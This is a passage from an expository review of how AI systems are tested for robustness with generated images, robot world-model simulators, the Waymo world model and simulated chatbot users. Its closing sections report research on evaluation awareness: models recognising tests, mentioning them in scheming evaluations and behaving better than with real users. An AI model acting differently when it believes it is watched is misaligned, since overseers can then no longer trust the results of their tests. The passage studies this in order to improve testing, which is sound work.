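The generated weather made the test too easy, whereas the worry about artefacts was that they would make it too hard. Dünkel and colleagues think, plausibly, that the real photographs were harder for reasons besides weather, such as noise, image size and poorer quality. But a natural shift usually includes such changes, and a developer who had relied on moderate generated snow would have expected 95% and got 70%.

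An image generator also reproduces associations from its training data. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", Stable Diffusion also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If a classifier then fails, testers can't tell which change caused the failure. The rendered elephant in the museum avoids this problem because a renderer, like a corruption program, adds only what somebody programmed. But an image generator asked for snow may also add winter coats, and testers currently have to give up some control to get that kind of realism.

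A test also cannot reveal failures on variation that the generator leaves out. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a classifier trained only on pictures from a fast, compressed version of the FLUX.2 generator scored 17% on real photographs of 100 classes, while one trained on 500 real photographs per class scored 77%. This gap suggests that a generator can leave out a lot of variation. Compression may explain part of the gap, so the result may not apply to every current generator. But anyone who needs a hundred thousand test pictures may be tempted to use a fast generator.

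### The work that people still do

| Test | Choosing what to vary | Judging realism | Checking the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leclerc and colleagues | The tester | People rebuilt scenes in a studio | The program knows it |
| Zhang and colleagues | An existing list of 547 settings | Students and paid workers | Students and paid workers |
| *SD-NAE* | The search, for hand-picked classes | The researchers | The researchers |
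| Prabhu and colleagues | A language model, within five categories | Filters, then a survey | Filters, then a survey |
| Dünkel and colleagues | 14 shifts, mostly modelled on earlier test sets | Comparison with real photographs | A filter tuned on human labels, then a spot check |

Checking labels has become much less work. For *ImageNet-D*, people had to inspect the images that survived selection. For *CNS-Bench*, students labelled about 2,700 difficult images to tune and test a filter, which then processed a benchmark of 192,168 images. Training the add-ons and generating the images took only about 2,350 GPU hours.

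Researchers now use language models to make some of the choices about what to vary. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a language model writes descriptions of improbable scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom, and an image generator draws them. People still designed the types of improbability and the prompts. When the researchers asked the language model for two common kinds of object at random, it repeatedly returned the same ones. Unfamiliar pictures are also easier to request than realistic future ones, because requesting the pictures that phones will take next winter requires knowing what they will show.

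Methods for judging realism have changed least. Both comparisons with reality, the rebuilt studio and the weather photographs, needed real pictures of the condition under test. A developer who has such pictures could test on them directly, so the generator is useful only if a few real pictures can validate many generated ones. The weather comparison used 371 photographs of snow, rain and fog, which were enough to reveal a gap of about 25 points in a generator that can produce any number of snow images.

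## Simulated worlds checked against real trials

A robotics team can recreate a generated tabletop scene with real objects, which isn't possible for a generated photograph of snowfall. If an image editor adds a toy penguin to a picture of the robot's workspace, the team can put a real toy penguin in the same place, run the robot and count its successes. Google DeepMind researchers did this for a range of changes in two studies, which give the most direct evidence on whether a robot's behaviour under generated shifts predicts its behaviour under real ones.

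Both studies tested robot arms controlled by a *policy*, here a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The aim was to predict a policy's success rate (the share of attempts in which it completes the task) under conditions missing from its training data.

### Forecasting failures from edited pictures

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit, all under fixed lighting and on a pink background. One is a hybrid that combines conventional route planning with learned movements, and the other uses learned movements throughout. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials. Their method, RoboART, forecasts how far that figure will fall under a new condition without moving the robot:

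1. People choose a change and describe it in words, such as a person standing close to the table.
2. Imagen 3, an image generator that can edit pictures, makes four edited versions of a photograph taken at the start of an ordinary attempt.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, compares the four with the original and picks the best. If none shows the intended change, the program discards the photograph.
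4. The program runs 100 edited pictures through the policy and measures how far each one is from the policy's training images.

The measurement in step 4 is an *anomaly score*. It uses φ(*o*), a list of numbers that the policy computes from an image *o* on the way to choosing a movement, and compares it with the lists for training images $o_i$:

$$s(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

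The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the score is 0 when the angle is zero and grows as the angle widens. In the experiments, the program averaged over the five or ten nearest training images. Because the comparison uses the policy's own numbers, a change that looks large to a person can still get a low score.

The program then uses ordinary photographs to set a threshold, chosen so that the share of them above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. The forecast success rate is the share of edited pictures below the threshold. For a policy that ordinarily succeeds 65% of the time, 35 of 100 ordinary photographs lie above the threshold. If 88 of 100 edited pictures lie above it, the forecast success rate is 12%.

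Garg and colleagues set their confidence threshold in the same way, but their method needs unlabelled images from the new setting. Here, the image editor supplies those images. The two methods also rest on similar assumptions. The one here assumes that the images unfamiliar to a policy are the ones on which it fails, which is not guaranteed.

So Majumdar's team built twelve test conditions and ran the robot in each. The conditions were red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table backgrounds; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop and a candle as distractions; a person near the table; and a table of a different height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts per condition, for more than 500 trials in all. The results table compares the forecasts with the real success rates. Its last two rows apply the same anomaly score to real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones.

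| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited pictures | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited pictures | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |

An error of 0.10 means the forecast missed the measured success rate by 10 percentage points. If the true rate is 50%, even a perfect forecast would miss the rate measured over twenty attempts by about 9 points on average. The hybrid policy's forecasts were therefore about as good as these trials could show. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise too, which seems generous.

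RoboART's forecasts were most useful where a sensible guess would have been wrong. In the real trials, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing closer than anyone had during training made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly forecast that the table height would reduce success far more. A developer might have worried more about the person, because the training demonstrations had objects all over the table and so seemed to prepare the policy for a small change in height.

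Forecasts from real photographs were no better than those from edited ones, and for the hybrid policy they were worse. Majumdar's team points out that each condition had only about 20 real photographs, compared with 100 edited ones. This plausibly explains the result, though the hybrid policy's 0.10 may also be partly luck. Image editing does not appear to be the main source of error, even though it left shadows unchanged when it changed the lighting and drew added objects inconsistently across the two cameras. The link between unfamiliarity and failure is more doubtful. The two policies also used different settings for the anomaly score, and the plain policy's forecasts were more sensitive to them. A developer who has run no trials under changed conditions has no results to use for tuning those settings.

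A ranking can still be used to choose where to collect more demonstrations. The team took the three conditions with the worst forecasts for the hybrid policy (blue lighting, a blue background and the changed table height), collected about an hour of demonstrations in each, and trained the policy further. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background for which it had no new demonstrations. Attributing this gain to the forecasts would require knowing how much three hours of demonstrations in randomly chosen conditions would have helped.

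### Acting out the whole attempt

RoboART uses only the picture at the start of an attempt, so it has no direct evidence of a policy that reaches for the right object and then drops it. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, instead ran policies inside a world model, which predicted the camera images that would follow from the robot's movements. They started from Veo 2, a general video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings. A test of a changed scene then goes as follows:

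1. An image editor, Nano Banana, alters a photograph from the overhead camera, and someone alters the robot's instruction if necessary.
2. Another version of Veo generates matching views for the robot's three other cameras.
3. The policy computes its next movements from these images, the world model generates the images that would result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.
4. A person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

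The team made four kinds of change. They put a red, green or blue cloth in the scene, added an unfamiliar soft toy of about 8 to 10 centimetres, added a larger one of about 25 to 30 centimetres, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush instead of the usual banana. They then recreated the generated scenes with real props as closely as they could. The study covers five tasks, eight versions of the policy and more than 1,600 real trials across ordinary and changed scenes.

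Policy A was the version that did best in ordinary scenes. The world model predicted that the toys would hurt its performance least, the cloths more and the unfamiliar objects most. The real trials gave the same broad order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the rank-violation score was 0.06, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

### What a low rank-violation score means

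The *rank-violation score*, in full the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how badly a simulator misorders a set of policies, or of conditions for one policy. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy *i* and $\hat R_i$ the predicted one, then

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference in success between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these differences over all policies. The average is 0 when the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.

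In this invented example, two simulators predict the success rates of three policies.

| Policy | Real | Simulator 1 | Worst violation | Simulator 2 | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 0 | 64% | 0.30 |
| Y | 60% | 30% | 0.10 | 62% | 0.10 |
| Z | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 66% | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.07 | | 0.23 |

Simulator 1 swaps only Y and Z, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so its score is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Simulator 2 puts Z first, above a policy whose real rate is 30 points higher, and scores 0.23. However, simulator 2's predictions miss the real rates by 11 points on average, compared with 23 for simulator 1. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing between the three policies, but unsuitable for deciding whether Policy X is reliable enough to release.

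Correlation also ignores the overall level, so halving every prediction would leave both measures unchanged. The Veo predictions could therefore have a correlation of 0.86 and a rank-violation score of 0.06 and still be too low. A correlation over only four conditions is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated figures would produce one of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. Comparing five policy versions under each kind of change adds to the evidence, because predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated across the versions for the cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there was little to rank.

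The generated videos can also show why a policy fails. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, Policy A reached for the more familiar banana instead. In another generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was to grab the block quickly. The gripper touched the hand in the video, and again when the team staged the scene with props. Looking for such failures in generated video avoids putting a real hand at risk. But Choromanski and colleagues describe individual cases, which don't show how often a predicted accident would really happen.

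The world model still makes visible mistakes. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Contact with small objects is difficult to generate, and the team describes consistent videos of a minute or more as a future goal.

### Simulators that invent success

The Veo model underestimated success rates, but other world models overestimate them, so a developer cannot correct every simulated rate by adding a few points. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe a method now known as WorldGym, in which a policy acts inside a world model and GPT-4o judges the videos. They used a policy called OpenVLA and made worse versions of it by adding random noise to its movements. The reference results came from a conventional, hand-built simulator rather than a real robot.

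| Policy | Success, reference simulator | Success, world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the ordinary policy's performance and overestimated that of every noisy policy. Quevedo's team had trained the world model partly on recordings of the ordinary policy, but the noisy movements were out-of-distribution for it, and it apparently generated successes that should not have happened. The judge, GPT-4o, is a less likely cause of the overestimates because it rarely mistook a failed attempt for a success in a separate check.

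Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model still ranks policies correctly. This is true of the three noisy policies, whose rank-violation score is 0. Including the ordinary policy raises the score to 0.29, because the world model ranks the slightly noisy policy above it. In real trials, the slightly noisy policy succeeds 9% of the time and the ordinary one 67%. The predicted success rates are uncertain by up to about 16 points, so a repeat might reverse the predicted order. But a developer relying on these predictions would have had no clear sign that the noise had ruined the policy.

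*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, warns that agreement between simulated and real rankings "depends on the policies tested". A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or benefits from the simulator's mistakes. This is a serious problem for tests of natural robustness, because a policy in an unfamiliar scene often makes unfamiliar movements, and the world model then has to handle both shifts at once.

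Later work suggests that invented success is common but not universal. In a small comparison with a real robot, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that two world models made tasks easier than they really were. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the same tendency in rival models, and less of it in its own. For *MiraBench* (2026), people judged about 30 generated videos per model, all of attempts that should have failed. One model showed a success in 60% of its videos, another in 38% and a third in none. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes extra training that cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator.

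Robustness testing depends especially on predicting how far success falls when a scene changes. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes, such as two positions of a basket, between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply in a conventional simulator. They then ran the same pairs in seven world models. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. Some understatement is likely because the researchers selected pairs for their large drops, and imperfect predictions tend to be less extreme. Even so, a developer using these models would often have missed a small change in a scene that makes a policy fail.

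### A correlation of 0.989

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement with real robots. They took starting images from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, and ran eight of the same policies in a world model for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o scored each of the 4,186 videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and the evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The rank correlation was 0.970 when GPT-4o gave credit for partial progress and 0.922 when it marked only success or failure.

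This is strong evidence that a world model can reproduce a ranking of existing policies in the kinds of scenes where people have already tested them. The team also used an image editor to change the backgrounds to places where nobody had tested the policies, such as an underwater station, a mine tunnel and a spacecraft. People removed the unusable pictures, leaving 746. The correlation was still 0.970, but it was measured against the ordinary leaderboard because there were no real trials in these places.

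The second figure shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order when the pictures changed, though Jeon and colleagues take it as a sign that the method could support reliable testing before robots go to such places. The policies might keep that order in a real mine too. But if a different policy did better there because of dust or poor light, a faithful simulation would have correlated less with the ordinary leaderboard. The Veo team's smaller study is better evidence about shifts, because it compared each changed scene with a real version of the same change.

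### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A few real trials can correct a simulator's absolute success rates. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both in simulation and on a real robot, and many more in simulation alone. If $f_i$ is the simulated outcome of scene *i* and $Y_i$ the real one, the simplest version of their estimate is

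$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{simulated only}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{paired}} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 48% of 1,000 simulated kitchens. In 40 other kitchens, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 50% in simulation. The simulator seems to underestimate success by 20 points, so the estimate of the real success rate is 48 + 20 = 68%. The method also gives a confidence interval, and its coverage guarantee holds however biased the simulator is.

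In experiments with a conventional physics simulator, the method needed a modest 20 to 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to reach similar precision. The 20-point correction comes from only 40 kitchens, so it is uncertain when simulation and reality often disagree about individual attempts. Even a simulator with the right average can be of little help if its failures occur in different kitchens from the real ones. Badithela and colleagues also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to save any real trials.

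The guarantee also requires the kitchens to be a random sample of those where people will use the robot, and this condition matters more for natural shift. A developer can draw a random sample from homes she has access to, but not from the homes of next year's customers.

### The Waymo World Model

Driving companies use similar simulators, but have published much less evidence about them. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce the images its cars' cameras would record and matching lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light.

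Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's movements, for example to test whether it could have safely proceeded where it actually yielded. They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and what other road users do. Or they can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or snow on a tropical street. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

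Some simulators only reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive, and the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo's model generates the missing parts. It has generated scenes with a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Genie 3 learned from a far wider range of videos than Waymo's cars have recorded, so this is a commercial example of a generator that can supply shifts missing from a developer's own data.

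Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurements comparing simulated with real driving. Waabi, a competitor, argues that the most direct test of a simulator is to run identical scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare how the vehicle behaves. Matching overall statistics, such as how often cars brake hard, is not enough. Although Waymo could hardly stage a tornado, it could run a paired test with a lorry parked across a test track, much as the robotics teams did with toys and cloths.

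Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo is also using these worlds for training. That may make the cars safer, but a generated flood is a weaker test of a car that has trained on generated floods. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026. An outsider cannot tell whether the simulations wrongly predicted that the cars would cope, correctly predicted trouble, or never included streets like those.

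### What people still have to supply

These studies weaken the claim that nobody can automate tests for natural shift. Once someone has named a dozen changes, a program can make the pictures, discard most of the bad ones and rank the changes by how much they will lower performance. Real trials have broadly confirmed such rankings for a few robot policies. Adding fifty more changes to the list would take little extra work. A developer with time for only three sets of real trials can sensibly use the ranking to choose them.

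Majumdar's team still wrote the lists themselves, choosing conditions already known to trouble policies that learn from demonstrations, including table height. They suggest that a program could extend a list automatically by adding changes similar to those with poor forecasts. Such a search might get from blue lighting to purple lighting, but it is less likely to get from lighting to table height. A language model could propose more varied changes, though someone would still have to judge which ones the robot will encounter.

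Some changes are also invisible in an image. A full kettle can look exactly like an empty one but weigh several times as much. RoboART cannot detect that difference, and a video model has to estimate the weight without visual evidence.

The overall failure rate in use depends on how often each condition occurs and how often the system fails under it. Suppose a robotaxi fails on 0.1% of ordinary trips and 40% of trips through flooded streets. If one trip in 100,000 meets a flood, the overall rate stays at about 0.1%. If one in 100 does, it rises to about 0.5%. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a model can generate a pedestrian stepping into a car's path without giving a reliable probability for that event. A well-checked simulator might supply the 40%, but the frequency of floods has to come from weather records and logs of real trips, and a company entering a new city has no trip logs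 from there.

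## Language models tested with simulated and with real users

A company that releases a chatbot does not know what people will type into it, just as a robotaxi company does not know how often a new city floods. But test messages are much easier to generate than floods, because a second language model can simulate customers, writing thousands of complaints overnight and answering the chatbot's questions. If these simulated customers behaved like real ones, developers could test a chatbot on new kinds of users with very little human work.

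### Fresh questions from an old recipe

Many tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. Once the questions have been on the web for a few years, they may end up in training data, and a high score may then come partly from the model having memorized the answers.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) checked for this as ImageNetV2 did for photographs. The researchers commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. The worst models did 8% worse on the new problems. Phi, Mistral and some Llama models seemed to have overfitted the old set, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no sign of it.

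Unlike on ImageNetV2, the strongest models lost little on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones and that the other models had memorised some of the old ones. (A model that gets nearly everything right could also hide a small difference in difficulty.)

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form but 62.5% of modified versions, though the modified versions may also have been harder.

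New questions reduce the effect of memorization, but they are still exam questions. An exam question contains every fact needed to answer it, and the examiner marks the model's reply. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply.

### The medical self-assessment study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about somebody falling ill. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have.

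The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups, each resembling the national population. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that led to the choice, for a total of 600 responses per group.

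Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The first and last columns below show how the models did alone. The middle column shows how often a relevant condition came up when a person described the case.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation | Chose the best action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
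| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used a search engine or their own knowledge, did about as well at choosing an action. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, even though the models by themselves named one about 95% of the time.

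In 16 of 30 conversation transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. Users also left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were relevant, so users chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

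Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods would have predicted these results. The first was a set of 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

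In the second method, a language model played the patient. It received the scenario, consulted the chatbot and answered the same two questions, in 300 conversations altogether. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. Their answers also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A 10-point increase in simulated accuracy was associated with an increase of only 2 to 3 points in people's accuracy for actions, and no increase for conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are uncertain, but all are far below the 10 points that a good simulation would give.

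The percentages are out of date, because all three models date from 2024. A newer chatbot may learn the missing symptoms by asking better questions, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will improve users' results. The participants were also acting, so they may have taken less care than a frightened patient would, but they had a written description of their symptoms, which a patient does not have. Neither limitation accounts for the failure of the two cheaper methods to predict what people did, because those methods used the same models and scenarios.

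### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Simulated users are now standard in tests of *agents*, language models that take actions such as changing a booking. In τ-bench, a well-known example, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. Another language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the final records are correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on the 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with one of them. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained to imitate users or sound human, but the researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty following the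 role-play instructions.

The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The real person typed only a name and postcode, failed the identity check, tried again and then could not say which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. The simulated customer gave its details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The real person repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated customer apologised and offered to go ahead with something else. An agent tested only on simulated customers like these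 has little practice getting information from people who are vague or annoyed.

Asking the simulator to be less helpful did not solve this. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the simulator predicted the agent's success with people less well than before.

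In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied the tasks and users for which simulation is inaccurate. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% success in simulation, and 30.8% of the time on tasks with 0%.

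The second gap may be partly luck, since a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the first gap. Success across all the retail tasks averaged 67.8% with this simulator, so tasks that happened to score 60% should on average have done slightly better when repeated, not much worse. Still, each level had only three tasks.

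The evidence for differences between users is stronger. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions missed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among young adults, the differences between countries were small and could have been due to chance. A change in who uses a system is a natural shift, and testing with one simulated customer would not have revealed the difference between these two groups.

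Conversations with real and simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who read only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

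An agent may succeed in a simulated conversation only because the simulated user made the task too easy. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that with existing simulators, 48.1% to 60.6% of an agent's successes came in conversations where the simulated user had broken its instructions, for example by revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled. A more tightly controlled simulator reduced this share to 33.6%.

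### Whether simulated users rank models correctly

Like world models for robots, simulated users can misjudge success rates and still put the models being tested in the right order.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using a profile the person had written two years earlier, and held its own conversations with the same four chatbots. The simulated users' overall ranking matched the real users', but each simulated user picked its person's favourite only 32.3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and people agreed with themselves 68.8% of the time on a similar measure.

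One reason is that the twins chose the first chatbot in the list 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias averaged out in the overall ranking. The twins also favoured safe policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or the war in Gaza. People's conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but the twins' conversations on that topic were much alike. The ranking therefore gives little evidence of how the chatbots would handle the more unusual things that people raise.

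*EIBench* (2026) tests how chatbots handle users' emotions. Rankings from two user simulators correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. Each simulator gave a higher score to the model it was built on, so a company that simulates its users with its own model may overrate its own product.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, set a harder task. They took 351 sessions in which people had worked with an agent on something like a web app or a game, and had six simulators play those users with nine agents. They compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with a ranking based on real users, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best simulator reached 0.67, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to real users' overall behaviour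 but reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs correct.

The reference ranking is imperfect. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user's reactions with categories such as acceptance, correction and rejection. The formula also counts the end of a session as a good sign, although some users presumably leave because they have given up.

One example shows how a simulator can rank agents in the wrong order. A user asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, while the other produced only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

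A person reading a conversation with a simulated user might not notice anything odd. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user can sound human and still approve work that a real user would send back. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into a simulator, including an instruction to approve broken work, to test whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect them. The measures from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten faults, and the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none.

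### When a model recognises the test

Language models have trained on a great deal of text about AI, including descriptions of AI tests, so a model may infer from an oddly tidy request that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. The model may then behave better than it would with a customer. An image classifier may react to traces left by an image generator, but it has no information about why somebody is showing it the picture.

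They have measured it in two ways. One is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several such figures from 2025. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. These rates come from particular safety tests, so they do not apply to every benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

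A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it, so the other approach is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* does this with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). An earlier study of nine models, done in 2025 with different transcripts, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

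These figures may overstate how well models recognise tests. The test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones included more long coding sessions, so a model could partly have been sorting by type of task. A model that can identify a test when asked may also never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. But the newest model from each of the three big companies scored highest, so the stronger models released since then can probably do better. When researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness in some models, safety-related behaviour changed, so recognising a test can affect its results.

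A test input for natural robustness therefore has to look like real use to the model as well as to a human reader, and the model may detect cues that the reader misses.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct remedy is to use messages that real people wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

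OpenAI tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, analysing about 1.3 million conversations and tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, which is stronger evidence than the three forecasts made afterwards. The forecasts were informative, and better than those based on deliberately difficult conversations. The new models also seemed aware of being tested at a level much closer to that in real use.

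Privacy limits what this method can cover and who can use it. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically, used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving its models, and published only overall figures. People who refuse may well discuss different topics, such as an illness or a legal dispute, and the forecasts would miss any failures specific to those topics. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same data. They can use public collections of conversations, as *EvalDetectBench* does, but people who share their chats are unlikely to be typical users. The method also needs existing conversations to replay, so a company cannot use it on its own data before it has users.

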